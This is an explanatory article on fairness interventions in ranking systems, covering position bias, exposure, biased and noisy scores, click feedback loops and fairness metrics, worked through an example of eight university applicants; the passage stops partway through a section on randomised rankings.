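# Fairness interventions in rankings: how they work and what they achieve

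## What a ranking does and what it could mean for it to be fair

Fair ranking is a field of computer science that studies how to order lists of people, or of things people offer, without putting anyone at an unjust disadvantage. Search engines, job platforms and admissions offices all produce such lists. They usually give each item one number, the score, sort by it, and show the result to someone who starts reading at the top. Researchers call this reader the user. Their term "providers" covers the job applicants in a list and the sellers or writers behind its items. A fairness intervention is a change to the ranking procedure meant to divide places or attention more justly among the providers.

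Fang, Singh and Tao (2024), in *Fairness in Search Systems*, trace the concern back to the 1970s, but they count only 14 papers on fairness in search for 2016. They count 28 for 2017, 58 for 2021 and 51 for 2023. Researchers are still taking up new cases. When Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) surveyed the field in *Fairness in Ranking*, they knew of no ranking method for traits that vary continuously, such as age. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) deals with such traits.

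### From features to a sorted list

Zehlike and colleagues explain the procedure with eight imaginary university applicants. For each applicant, the admissions officer adds up three marks, all on a scale from 1 to 5: the high-school grade average and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, the American admissions test. Applicant b has 4, 5 and 5, which makes 14. The others score 12 (c), 11 (d), 10 (e), 8 (f), 7 (k), 6 (l) and 4 (o). Applicants b, c, e and l are men, and d, f, k and o are women. The officer will interview the four applicants with the highest totals, starting with the highest.

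Sorting by score gives b c d e f k l o, the *score order*. Half of the applicants are women, but only one of the four interviews goes to a woman. An officer who wants the interviews to reflect the proportion of women among the applicants could swap e and f, which puts two women in the first four. The first two places would still go to men, and interviews follow the order of the list, so the officer might want balance higher up the list as well. Swapping c and d too gives b d c f e k l o, the *alternating order*, in which men and women alternate.

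The officer's sum is a formula that a person wrote. The other common way to get a score is to train a model on past cases, here the records of earlier students, to predict how each new applicant will do. In the same example, a model for science and mathematics subjects gives k the lowest score of the eight and a model for the humanities gives k the highest, while b and c drop from joint first to joint last. A score therefore makes sense only for a given purpose. It is meant to estimate how well the candidate would serve that purpose, which is called relevance, or merit when the items are people, and which nobody observes directly.

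Most research on fair machine learning deals with classification, where a system gives each person a label such as "good credit risk". A bank can approve all eight applicants if all eight look sound, but in a ranking, f cannot move up to fourth place unless somebody moves down, and two equally good candidates cannot share a place. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that because hiring software returns an ordered shortlist, definitions of fairness from classification apply to it only imperfectly.

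### Position bias and exposure

An item's position in a ranking matters because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom, regardless of which items are there. This tendency is called position bias. Ordinary click records are a poor guide to its size because a decent ranking puts good items at the top, and those items would attract clicks anywhere. Experimenters address this problem by moving items to different positions.

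Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, describe a study in which volunteers searched with Google and some of them saw the top two results in reverse order. When the upper result in a reversed pair was better, the volunteers clicked it 16 times out of 28 and the lower one twice. When the lower result was better, they still clicked the upper one 12 times out of 36 and the lower one 9 times. Quality affected clicks, but a worse result in first place got slightly more of them than a better result in second. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, shuffled the reading suggestions in two research tools. The top place drew 53% more clicks in one tool and 87% more in the other than it would have drawn without position bias.

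It is less clear whether people think worse of low-placed items or simply never get to them. In the experiments of *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), each step down the page cut the odds of a click on an accurate result by about 16%, but participants' trustworthiness ratings did not change with rank. *The Power of Rankings*, which analyses a field experiment at the travel site Expedia, likewise found that position changed what customers looked at but not what they bought once they had looked. Evidence from Thumbtack, a marketplace for plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, is less consistent with this. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) reports that customers' contacts fell faster down the ranking than the company's estimate of quality, even when ten or more professionals had appeared on the customer's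 screen. Customers may, however, have scrolled past some of them without considering them. When Thumbtack swapped pairs of professionals at random, it found a large position bias, steep over the first few places and nearly flat on the second page, but much smaller than it had inferred from its ordinary records.

Demsyn-Jones uses a simple model that runs through much of the field:

chance of a contact = chance that the item is relevant × chance that the user examines its place

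The second factor depends on the place alone. It is the item's exposure, the attention that its place brings it. Where a system draws the order at random, exposure is the average over all the orders it might draw. Researchers seldom have measurements for their own setting, so they usually borrow a standard curve:

exposure = 1 / log₂(position + 1)

First place then has an exposure of 1, and the two orders of the eight applicants look like this:

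| Place | Exposure | Score order | Alternating order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | b (man, 14) | b (man, 14) |
| 2 | 0.63 | c (man, 12) | d (woman, 11) |
| 3 | 0.50 | d (woman, 11) | c (man, 12) |
| 4 | 0.43 | e (man, 10) | f (woman, 8) |
| 5 | 0.39 | f (woman, 8) | e (man, 10) |
| 6 | 0.36 | k (woman, 7) | k (woman, 7) |
| 7 | 0.33 | l (man, 6) | l (man, 6) |
| 8 | 0.32 | o (woman, 4) | o (woman, 4) |

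The exposures add up to about 3.95 in any order, so when one applicant gains exposure, others lose it. The curve is a convention, and Zehlike and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of exposure. It drops by 37% between first and second place, much more than the 16% fall in the odds of a click in the search experiments.

### What sorting does for the user

The same curve gives the usual measure of how much a list is worth to its reader, discounted cumulative gain. One multiplies each score by the exposure of its place and adds up the results, often for the first few places only. For the first four places of the score order the sum is

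14/1 + 12/1.585 + 11/2 + 10/2.322 = 31.4

and for the alternating order

14/1 + 11/1.585 + 12/2 + 8/2.322 = 30.4.

By this measure, the officer gives up about 3% of the list's value to get an even split. Most of the loss comes from interviewing f instead of e, which lowers the value by 0.86, while putting d above c lowers it by 0.13.

No order can beat the score order on this measure. Singh and Joachims (2018) explain why in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*. If a less useful item is above a more useful one, swapping them raises the total by the difference in usefulness times the difference in attention between the two positions. Any list that is out of order can therefore be improved by swaps until it is sorted. The argument works for any attention curve that falls from the top down, not just the logarithmic one.

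In information retrieval, this rule of sorting items by their probability of being relevant is called the probability ranking principle. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives a second justification for it. Sorting this way maximises the expected number of relevant candidates an employer sees, wherever they stop reading.

Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the rule holds only under certain assumptions. The main problem he identified is that it treats each document independently of the others, although a second article that repeats the first is worth little to someone who has just read the first. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) adds the condition that the relevance figures be unbiased and consistent, and much of the dispute about fair ranking concerns this condition.

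### Fair to whom

Sorting by relevance developed in library search, where the books being ranked had no stake in their position. Job applicants have a stake because exposure largely determines who gets an interview. Singh and Joachims argue that a ranking system therefore has duties to those it ranks as well as to its users. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes provider fairness from user fairness, which it calls "consumer" fairness. Provider fairness concerns how a system divides visibility and its rewards among those in the list. User fairness concerns whether the system works as well for some users as for others. On a job site, the same woman can be a provider when a recruiter's search returns her profile, and a user when she searches for vacancies and gets worse suggestions than a man would.

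Researchers have built measures for both individual and group provider fairness. Individual fairness means that similar candidates get similar treatment. Group fairness requires some kind of equality between groups, usually between a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, and everyone else. The alternating order does well on group fairness but is open to criticism on individual fairness, since e loses an interview to f, who scored two points less.

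Individuals can also object to the score order. Applicants c and d are one point apart, but c gets a quarter more exposure. *Fair ranking* (2022), the main critical review of the field, warns that such small differences in estimated relevance can become large differences in attention. The cut after fourth place is even harsher. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) proves that a procedure with only a few possible outcomes, such as interview or no interview, cannot in general treat all similar people similarly, because some people who are nearly alike will get different outcomes. This is one reason some later methods draw the order at random.

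### Two assumptions about scores

Whether e has a just complaint against f depends on what the scores mean. Among the eight applicants, the men average 10.5 points and the women 7.5. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities a decision should be based on, such as ability or perseverance, from the measurements used in their place, such as test marks and survey answers. They describe two assumptions about how the qualities and the measurements are related.

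The first is "what you see is what you get", the assumption that measured differences between people match the real ones up to a small error. On this view, the three-point gap is a gap in merit, and a procedure is fair if it treats people with similar scores similarly.

The second assumption, "we're all equal", is that the real qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so a gap in scores between groups must come from the way society or the test produced the scores. On a moral reading, the groups may well differ, but through causes outside their members' control, such as bad schools, and the decision should disregard those differences. The mathematics is the same either way. Friedler and colleagues prove that under this assumption a procedure that gives all groups similar outcomes does not discriminate.

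The choice can change which ranking of the eight applicants is judged better. Suppose that past disadvantage lowered each woman's score by exactly three points. Correcting for this puts d level with b at 14 and raises f to 11, so the best four are b, d, c and f. With these scores, the first four places are worth 33.6 in the alternating order and 32.9 in the score order. The alternating order's 3% loss appeared only because the women's marks were too low, and the officer who sorted by those marks chose the worse list. But if the marks were right, the alternating order gives e's interview to a weaker candidate.

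Scores alone cannot show which assumption is true, because the real qualities cannot be observed. Zehlike and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2015 SAT in which Black test-takers averaged 428 in mathematics and white test-takers 534. This gap reflects a difference in readiness for university under the first assumption and unequal schooling under the second. Evidence about the test itself helps somewhat. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal SAT questions function differently for African-American test-takers, which counts against taking those scores at face value. The finding does not establish that the groups are equal in their real qualities, because a skewed test can exaggerate a difference that is partly real.

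### How the survey classifies the methods

Zehlike and colleagues classify fair-ranking methods in four ways. One is by aim, which covers what a method assumes about scores and which idea of equal opportunity it reflects. Under the formal idea, the best-qualified candidate wins, regardless of how they became qualified. More demanding ideas aim to remove the effect of circumstances such as class or race. One of these leads to ranking each group separately and taking a set number from the top of each list, which can produce the alternating order. Many methods fit none of these ideas cleanly, often because they combine fairness and usefulness goals in a single formula.

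The survey also classifies methods by how they represent groups. Some handle only one two-way division, such as men and women. Others handle several traits at once, which matters because a list can have enough women and enough Black candidates but hardly any Black women. It also classifies methods by the kind of bias they address, which may already exist in society, arise from technical factors such as position bias, or emerge in use, as when people come to trust whatever a system puts first.

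Fairness methods differ in where they intervene. If a ranking uses a written formula, the designer can adjust the candidates' scores, change the formula, or rearrange the finished list, for instance to meet a representation constraint, a rule on how many members of a group must appear near the top. If it uses a trained model, the corresponding options are to repair the training data, build the fairness goal into training (in-processing), or reorder the model's output (re-ranking, or post-processing). Re-ranking can guarantee a protected group its share of visible places in every list. In-processing can't guarantee this, because a model that meets the fairness goal during training may miss it on new candidates.

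## How sorting by a single score produces a biased list

How much these methods can achieve depends on how the list came to disadvantage a group. Sorting doesn't use group membership, but the sorted list keeps every error in the scores, and sorting can turn a small difference between groups into a large difference in who gets seen. Several of the causes described here can operate at once, and it is seldom possible to tell from the list alone which ones are responsible.

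### Scores that mark one group down

The people or tests behind the scores may undervalue one group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model a hiring committee that does this without meaning to. It judges majority applicants correctly but divides the potential of every minority applicant by a fixed number greater than 1. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, carry the model over to rankings and write it as a multiplication:

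observed score = β × true score

Here β is 1 for the favoured group and less than 1 for the other. Celis and colleagues multiply the factors for people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, so a person with factors of 0.8 and 0.9 gets 72% of the score they deserve.

Suppose the four women among the eight university applicants received only three quarters of their true totals. Then d should have had 14.7 instead of 11, f 10.7 instead of 8, k 9.3 instead of 7, and o 5.3 instead of 4. The correct order is d b c f e k l o. The officer who sorts by the observed totals puts d, the best applicant, third and gives f's interview to e. As with the fixed three-point deduction, the list also loses value, since by the true scores its first four places are worth 33.2 instead of 34.1. But a multiplicative markdown takes the most points from the strongest women, with d losing 3.7 and o only 1.3.

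The number of people a markdown excludes depends on how selective the employer is. Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, consider two groups of equal size whose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Take β = 0.8 and an institution with places for a fifth of all candidates, which is 40% of the size of one group. Its cut-off s solves

(1 − s) + (1 − s/0.8) = 0.4

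where each bracket is the fraction of one group that gets in. The solution is s = 0.71, which admits 29% of the favoured group and 11% of the other. If there are places for only a tenth of the candidates, the cut-off rises to 0.8. That is the highest score anyone in the marked-down group can reach, so the whole group is out.

The effect is much milder if true scores follow a power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume this because citations, downloads and sales tend to. The chance that a true score is at least t is then t^−(1+δ), and the marked-down group's selection rate is β^(1+δ) times the other group's rate, wherever the cut-off lies. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, that is 64% for both the top tenth and the top thousandth. Predicting who will be missing from the top of a list therefore requires knowing how true scores are distributed as well as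 the size of the markdown.

Kleinberg and Raghavan cite evidence of such markdowns from research on the evaluation of scientists, in which committees gave women and minority candidates less credit for the same achievement. Their model also assumes that potential has the same distribution in both groups (the "we're all equal" assumption). Their method for estimating the bias from a committee's past hires relies on the same assumption, so it would count any real difference between the groups as bias.

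Another way to look for a markdown is to check how people perform after they get in. If one group has to clear a higher bar, its admitted members should perform better on average. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates this effect for a population where the median candidate has a 5% chance of success and the employer takes the top tenth. With a fairly strong bias, 34% of the admitted members of the disfavoured group succeed, compared with 18% of those from the favoured group. Arbuzov also cites a study of early-stage investment which found that, among the startups that a male investor showed interest in, those led by women did better than those led by men. The check can mislead, however, because if the groups differ in average quality, their admitted members can perform differently even when the scoring is unbiased.

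### Choosing what to score

A score can also be right about everyone and still put the wrong people on top, because it predicts something other than what the user needs. The science and humanities predictions that Zehlike and colleagues give for the eight applicants show how far this can change the interview list:

| Score | First four places | Women among them |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of marks | b, c, d, e | 1 |
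| Predicted science result | b, c, e, o | 1 |
| Predicted humanities result | k, f, o, then d or e (tied) | 3 or 4 |

Ranking by science marks instead of the sum of marks moves applicant o from last to joint third and applicant d from third to seventh. The number of women the officer interviews depends mainly on which subject the officer has in mind, and the officer may never have considered that this choice affects women.

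Even when the purpose is fixed, someone has to decide how much each mark counts. If the officer drops the mathematics test, d ties with b for first place. *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary college that gives admission-test scores and school grades equal weight and finds 150 women among its top 500 applicants. Weights of 45% and 55% raise the number to the 200 the college had expected. Few admissions officers could say why 50–50 is a better formula than 45–55. The choice of weights can also be abused. According to the same paper, American colleges once gave heavy weight to applicants' family ties to the college in order to admit fewer Jewish students.

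Training a model on past cases still requires somebody to choose the outcome it predicts. Asudeh and colleagues point out that a university cares about its students' success in later life, which is hard to define and takes decades to observe. A model is likely to predict grades after enrolment instead, because those are on file.

The selection of past cases can also bias a model. Zehlike and colleagues imagine a model that learns from six of the eight applicants, all except d and l. The three men in this sample have total marks of 14, 12 and 10, and the three women have 8, 7 and 4. The model could learn that being a man predicts a high total and then rank l above d, although l has 6 points and d has 11. With six cases, the pattern is obviously an accident, but a large data set can have the same defect if an employer's earlier decisions determined who is in it.

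### Small gaps in score, large gaps in exposure

Suppose now that the scores are accurate and measure the right thing. Singh and Joachims describe a job site that shows employers six applicants for a post in software engineering. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant suitable. Sorting puts the men in the first three places. With the standard attention curve, the average exposures are

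men: (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.71

women: (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.39

The women are 4% less relevant on average and get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims report a 30% shortfall, which does not match their own curve.) The exposures would be the same if the women trailed by a thousandth of a point or by half a point, because sorting uses only the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them.

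Every employer who runs the search gets the same order, so the same three women come last every time, even though at least three quarters of those employers would consider each of them suitable. The loss would matter less if it fell on different people each time. Singh and Joachims add that prejudice among just 3% of employers could produce the gap of 0.03. Sorting would then put the women last for all the other employers too. The women would lose less with a flatter attention curve, but any curve that falls from the top down puts them behind.

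### Why the top of the list is most affected

Unlike in the six-applicant example, the groups' scores usually overlap, and the lower-scoring group then becomes rarer towards the top of the list. The cut-offs below are for two groups of equal size whose scores are normally distributed with the same spread and whose averages are half a standard deviation apart. Each cut-off is given in standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average.

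| Cut-off | Higher-scoring group above it | Lower-scoring group above it | Lower-scoring group's share of those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 1 | 16% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.62% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.023% | 15% |

The reason lies in the shape of the bell curve, which falls away faster the further out one goes. At any given score t, the number of people from the lower-scoring group for each person from the other is

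e^(−t/2 − 1/8)

which shrinks by 39% with every further standard deviation.

When more people apply for the same number of places, the lower-scoring group gets a smaller share of them. An employer with ten interviews to offer and 25 applicants has a cut-off score close to 0, and about 38% of the interviews go to the lower-scoring group. With 700 applicants, the cut-off is close to 2 and the share drops to about 21%, although neither the test nor the applicants' abilities have changed. The group is also scarcest at the top of the list, which gets the most attention.

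These figures assume normally distributed scores. With power-law scores and a multiplicative markdown, the share would stay the same however high the cutoff. Real distributions can also differ in shape as well as in average. In the analysis of 2015 SAT mathematics scores that Zehlike and colleagues cite, white students' scores were roughly normal, Black and Latino students' scores clustered near the bottom, and Asian students' scores clustered near the top, so averages alone would poorly predict who reaches the highest marks.

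### Scores that are more precise for one group

Two groups can be equally relevant on average, with unbiased scores for both, and still fare very differently when ranked by score. Suppose each group has 100 members, half of whom are relevant. The system has more information about group A, so its scores are more spread out, with 50 people at 0.9 and 50 at 0.1. In group B, 50 people have a score of 0.6 and 50 have 0.4. The scores are calibrated, meaning that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 are relevant, and likewise for the other values.

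Sorting puts the 50 people who score 0.9 first, so the top quarter of the list is all group A. An employer who stops there has seen 45 of the 50 relevant people in A and none of the 50 in B. The relevant members of B rank below most of those in A only because the system can't distinguish them from the rest of their group.

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* has a larger example, with 12,000 applicants for 500 university places. Of the 10,000 majority applicants, a model gives 1,000 a probability of 0.9 of being qualified and the rest 0.01. It can't distinguish between the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them 0.1. The staff read from the top and fill the class from the first 1,000 files, about 900 of them from qualified applicants. They never open a minority file, although about 200 of the minority applicants are qualified. A model can fail to distinguish between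 applicants in a group because it has too little past data or because their applications lack information. For instance, some American schools do not offer advanced-placement courses, so their pupils have no advanced-placement grades to report.

Sorting by a single score can also favor the group whose scores are less precise. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) assumes that true quality has the same normal distribution in two groups, but that estimates of it contain more random error for one of them. The paper suggests lack of experience as one cause, since a recruiter may judge graduates of domestic schools more accurately than graduates of foreign ones. If the employer sorts by the raw estimates and selects fewer than half of the candidates, the group with the noisier estimates gets more than its share, because random error spreads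 its estimates out and puts more overestimated candidates at the top. If the employer selects more than half, that group gets less than its share, because the same spread puts more underestimated candidates at the bottom, below the cutoff.

An employer who knows how noisy each estimate is would not take it at face value. The best guess at a candidate's quality is then

expected quality = r × estimate + (1 − r) × group average

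where r is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the estimates. The noisier the estimates, the smaller r is and the closer everyone in the group moves to the average. In Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021), *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, this correction reverses the result, and a selective employer now takes too few people from the noisier group. The economist Edmund Phelps had used the same mechanism to explain racial differences in wages.

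A calculation shows both effects. Suppose true quality has the same average and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the employer sees it exactly in one group but with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1 in the other. On raw estimates, 16% of the well-known group and 24% of the poorly known group are more than 1 point above average. The correction, with r = ½ for the poorly known group, lowers that group's share to 8% and leaves the well-known group's at 16%.

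Any repair for unequal precision therefore has to begin by finding out whether a ranking's scores behave like raw or corrected estimates. Emelianov and colleagues associate raw estimates with procedures that ignore group membership, such as admission by a standardised test. Models that predict relevance from past data behave more like corrected estimates, because they give middling predictions when there is little data on a person. In hiring software of this kind, the group with less data is likely to lose out.

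### Clicks as training data

The scores discussed so far come from outside the ranking, but many systems learn them from users' clicks on earlier lists, because clicks cost nothing to collect and expert judgements are expensive. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, explain the problem with treating a click as a sign of relevance and the absence of a click as a sign of irrelevance. Their basic model, which Demsyn-Jones also uses, calculates the chance of a click as an item's relevance times the chance that the user examines it.

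If the six job seekers' chances of being examined follow the standard curve, 80% of employers click on the first man and 0.43 × 0.77 = 33% click on the first woman, who is in fourth place. On average, 56% of employers click on each man and 30% on each woman. A model that treats click rates as relevance will learn that the men are almost twice as relevant as the women, although their true average relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76. If the women's CVs share features, such as a women's college or a career break, the model may also give lower scores to new applicants who have them.

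The initial order may not reflect any difference in quality. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020) describes a news site that sorts 20 articles by how often people have read them. Articles that happen to get a few early readers move up, more people see them there, and their lead grows. If two items are each relevant to half of all users, the one in first place gets about 500 clicks from 1,000 users and the one in second place about 315. The extra clicks then seem to confirm that the order was right. According to the paper, this process could preserve or increase existing unfairness when job applicants are ranked.

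Joachims and colleagues correct for this effect by dividing each click by the chance that a user examines the position where it occurred, which turns the 315 clicks back into 500. The method needs a good estimate of that chance, which must be above zero. It cannot help the 2,000 minority applicants whose files nobody opens, because they have no clicks to correct. The system gets no data on which of them are qualified, so its scores for the group remain imprecise.

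Feedback can also arise when people, rather than software, do the choosing. Arbuzov simulates a team of twelve, made up of two types of people, that chooses each new member from 60 applicants. After 40 replacements, 15% of teams are at least three quarters one type if members have no preference for their own type. If members favour their own type by one standard deviation of true quality, 65% are. When there are more applicants for each opening, a weaker preference is enough to make a small majority grow, because the best few applicants in a large pool are close in quality and a slight preference decides between them. Arbuzov has not estimated how strong such preferences are in any real team.

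### What a rule on the finished list can correct

Suppose the admissions officer leaves the scores alone and requires two women among the first four. If every woman's total is three quarters of what it should be, the women are still in the right order among themselves, so the officer picks d and f along with b and c, and those are the four best applicants. Celis and colleagues prove that some set of minimum numbers can always undo the effect of this kind of reduction, although the right numbers depend on the true scores.

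A rule on places also directly addresses the gap in exposure between the six job seekers, because the places themselves cause the harm. Alternating men and women, starting with a man, raises the women's average exposure from 0.39 to 0.47 and reduces the list's value to employers by less than 0.2%. In the example with two bell curves, a rule can restore the lower-scoring group's share at the top just as easily, but whether that corrects an error depends on which of the two assumptions about scores holds.

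If the score measures the wrong thing, the rule only hides the problem. An officer who wants science students but sorts by the sum of marks will again pick d and f, while o, the best woman according to the science model, stays in last place. The list now has the right number of women but not the ones the officer wants, and checking only the number won't reveal the mistake.

Unequal precision can stay hidden in the same way. If the employer takes 25 people from each group, it selects 45% of the suitable people in group A but only 30% of those in group B. Of those selected, 90% of the A members and 60% of the B members are suitable. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves that when two equally good groups have the same selection rate, those selected from the group with noisier decisions are on average no better than the others, and usually worse. A manager who compares the new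 hires might conclude that B's members are weaker or that the rule favoured them, when the employer only knew less about them. Emelianov and colleagues find that equal selection rates improve the average quality of those selected if the employer had been sorting by raw estimates, but reduce it if the employer had already corrected for noise.

When a model learns from clicks, a rule on the list only partly corrects the bias. In the alternating order, the six job seekers' click rates average 50% for the men and 36% for the women. That gap is smaller than the one between 56% and 30%, but still far from the true difference in relevance. A model trained on those clicks would still underrate the women unless its designers also corrected for position.

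## How unfairness in a ranked list is measured

The simplest check on a ranking is to count how many women are near the top. This count ignores merit, the order of candidates within the top places, and everyone ranked below them. Researchers have therefore proposed many other measures. In *Measuring Group Advantage*, Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021) divide the common measures into three families: those that count group members near the top, those that add up exposure, and those that compare pairs of candidates. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same list, as they do for the alternating order of the eight applicants.

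### Counting group members near the top

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, define a measure that the networking site LinkedIn has used on its own results:

Skew@k = ln(group's share of the first k places / group's target share)

A negative skew means that a group has fewer places than its target. In the score order, women have one of the first four places. If each group's target is its share of the applicants, which is half, the women's Skew@4 is ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69 and the men's is ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41. Because of the logarithm, having half the target and having twice the target give skews of the same size with opposite signs. (An example in Geyik and colleagues' paper gives the logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value, but their formula gives −0.69.) Because each group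 has its own skew, Geyik and colleagues also report the lowest, MinSkew@k, and the highest, MaxSkew@k.

The result depends heavily on k. In the alternating order, women's Skew@4 is 0, but their Skew@3 is −0.41. In the score order, the first two places contain no women, so women's Skew@2 is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, avoid choosing a single k by checking the list at every tenth place and giving the early checks more weight. Their normalised discounted difference is

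rND = (1/Z) × sum over i = 10, 20, 30, … of |group's share of the first i − group's share of the whole list| / log₂ i

where Z is the largest value the sum could take for a list of the same composition. A value of 0 is fair and 1 is as unfair as possible. A list of eight has no tenth place, so the formula can't judge it. With checks at places 2, 4, 6 and 8 instead, the score order gets 0.77 and the alternating order gets 0.

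A variant called rRD compares the ratio of protected to other candidates, and Yang and Stoyanovich advise against it when the protected group is the majority. Another, rKL, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions that can handle more than two groups. It is still in use, for instance in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026). Geyik and colleagues check it at every place and call the result NDKL:

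NDKL = weighted average over all prefixes of [sum over groups of share × ln(share / target)]

The weight of a prefix that ends at place i is 1 / log₂(i + 1). The part in brackets is an average of the groups' skews, weighted by their shares. NDKL is 0.31 for the score order and 0.19 for the alternating order. No order of these eight applicants has a lower NDKL than the alternating order, because the first prefix contains only one person and therefore only one sex. That prefix accounts for about 95% of the alternating order's value.

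NDKL also doesn't show which group is worse off. If every man in the score order traded places with a woman, it would still be 0.31. Values from different measures aren't comparable either. When Yang and Stoyanovich ranked almost 7,000 criminal defendants by their predicted risk of reoffending and compared Black defendants with the rest, they got an rND of 0.44 and an rKL of 0.17. Ranking by number of earlier arrests gave an rND of 0.23 and an rKL of 0.04.

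An imbalance near the top can also arise by chance. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, build a measure from the statistical test in a re-ranking algorithm called FA\*IR. For each prefix, they calculate the probability of seeing that few group members or fewer if each place went to the group with its target probability, and then they average these probabilities. If a coin toss decided each place, men would take both of the first two places 25% of the time, and women would take at most one of the first four 31% of the time. The score order on its own is therefore weak evidence of a biased procedure.

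### Adding up exposure

Women in first and second place get much more attention than women in third and fourth, although Skew@4 is the same. Exposure measures take this into account. The simplest one compares group averages:

exposure ratio = women's average exposure / men's average exposure

With the standard attention curve, the ratio is 0.39/0.60 = 0.65 in the score order and 0.43/0.56 = 0.78 in the alternating order. If fairness means equal exposure, the ratio should be 1, so women are still at a disadvantage in the alternating order. This is because each woman is one place below a man, and attention drops most between first and second place.

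Attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF, compares each group's share of total exposure with a target share. Women get 39% of the exposure in the score order and 44% in the alternating order. Raj and Ekstrand recommend this measure for single lists because it works with several groups, with people whose group is uncertain, and with different attention curves and targets.

Singh and Joachims argue that exposure should be proportional to relevance. Their measure divides the exposure ratio by the ratio of the groups' average relevance, which is 7.5/10.5 = 0.714 if one takes the applicants' scores at face value:

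score order: 0.651 / 0.714 = 0.91

alternating order: 0.781 / 0.714 = 1.09

By this measure, women get 9% less exposure per point of merit than men in the score order and 9% more in the alternating order.

A second version replaces exposure with expected clicks (exposure times relevance). It gives 0.62 for the score order and 0.77 for the alternating order, so the alternating order now counts as unfair to women. The difference comes mostly from b, who has both the highest score and the most exposure and so gives the men a large share of the clicks. If b and d traded places at the top of the alternating order, the ratio would rise from 0.77 to 1.23.

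The click version has one clear advantage, which is that it responds to the order within each group, while exposure per merit does not, as *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) proves. If the weakest woman, o, swapped places with the strongest, d, the women's average exposure and average merit would stay the same, and so would their ratio.

Both versions need relevance scores with a meaningful zero. If the officer's three marks ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, everyone's total would drop by three points. The ratio of the averages would fall to 4.5/7.5 = 0.6, and the score order's exposure per merit would rise from 0.91 to 1.08. The score order would then seem to favour women, although the applicants and their places are the same. When Schumacher and colleagues added a constant to the relevance scores of Wikipedia articles in five searches,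 the measured result changed in two of them from favouring the protected group to disfavouring it.

### Comparing pairs

Pairwise measures do not need an attention curve. The eight applicants form 16 pairs of one man and one woman. The woman ranks above the man in 4 of these pairs (25%) in the score order and in 6 (38%) in the alternating order. If the groups were treated equally, the woman would rank higher in half of the pairs.

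Another version takes relevance into account. It compares two probabilities:

accuracy for women = chance that a woman is above a man, given that she is more relevant

accuracy for men = chance that a man is above a woman, given that he is more relevant

If the scores are right, the score order puts every pair in the right order, so both figures are 100%. In the alternating order, the women's figure is still 100%, but the men's is 83% because d is above c and f is above e.

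A sorted list always passes this check against its own scores, so the measure needs separate evidence of relevance, such as later performance. Suppose such evidence showed that every woman's total was only three quarters of what it should have been. The woman would then be the better candidate in seven of the 16 pairs, but the score order would have only four of those seven right, or 57%. It would have all nine of the other pairs right, and the 43-point gap between the two rates would reveal the markdown.

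| Measure | Fair value | Score order | Alternating order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's Skew@4 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| NDKL | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Exposure ratio, women to men | 1 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Exposure per merit, women to men | 1 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Clicks per merit, women to men | 1 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Mixed pairs with the woman above | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| Pairwise accuracy, women minus men | 0 | 0 | +17 points |

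### Measuring a randomised ranking

When a system chooses its order at random, expected exposure is the average over the lists it might show. If the admissions officer tosses a coin to choose between the two orders, the women's expected exposure is 0.411 and the men's is 0.577. The ratio is 0.713, almost exactly the merit ratio of 0.714, so exposure is closer to proportional to merit than under either order alone.

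*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), by Fernando Diaz and colleagues, sets a different target. It imagines an ideal system that always places more relevant items above less relevant ones and shuffles items that are equally relevant. The measure is the squared distance from the exposure that this system would give:

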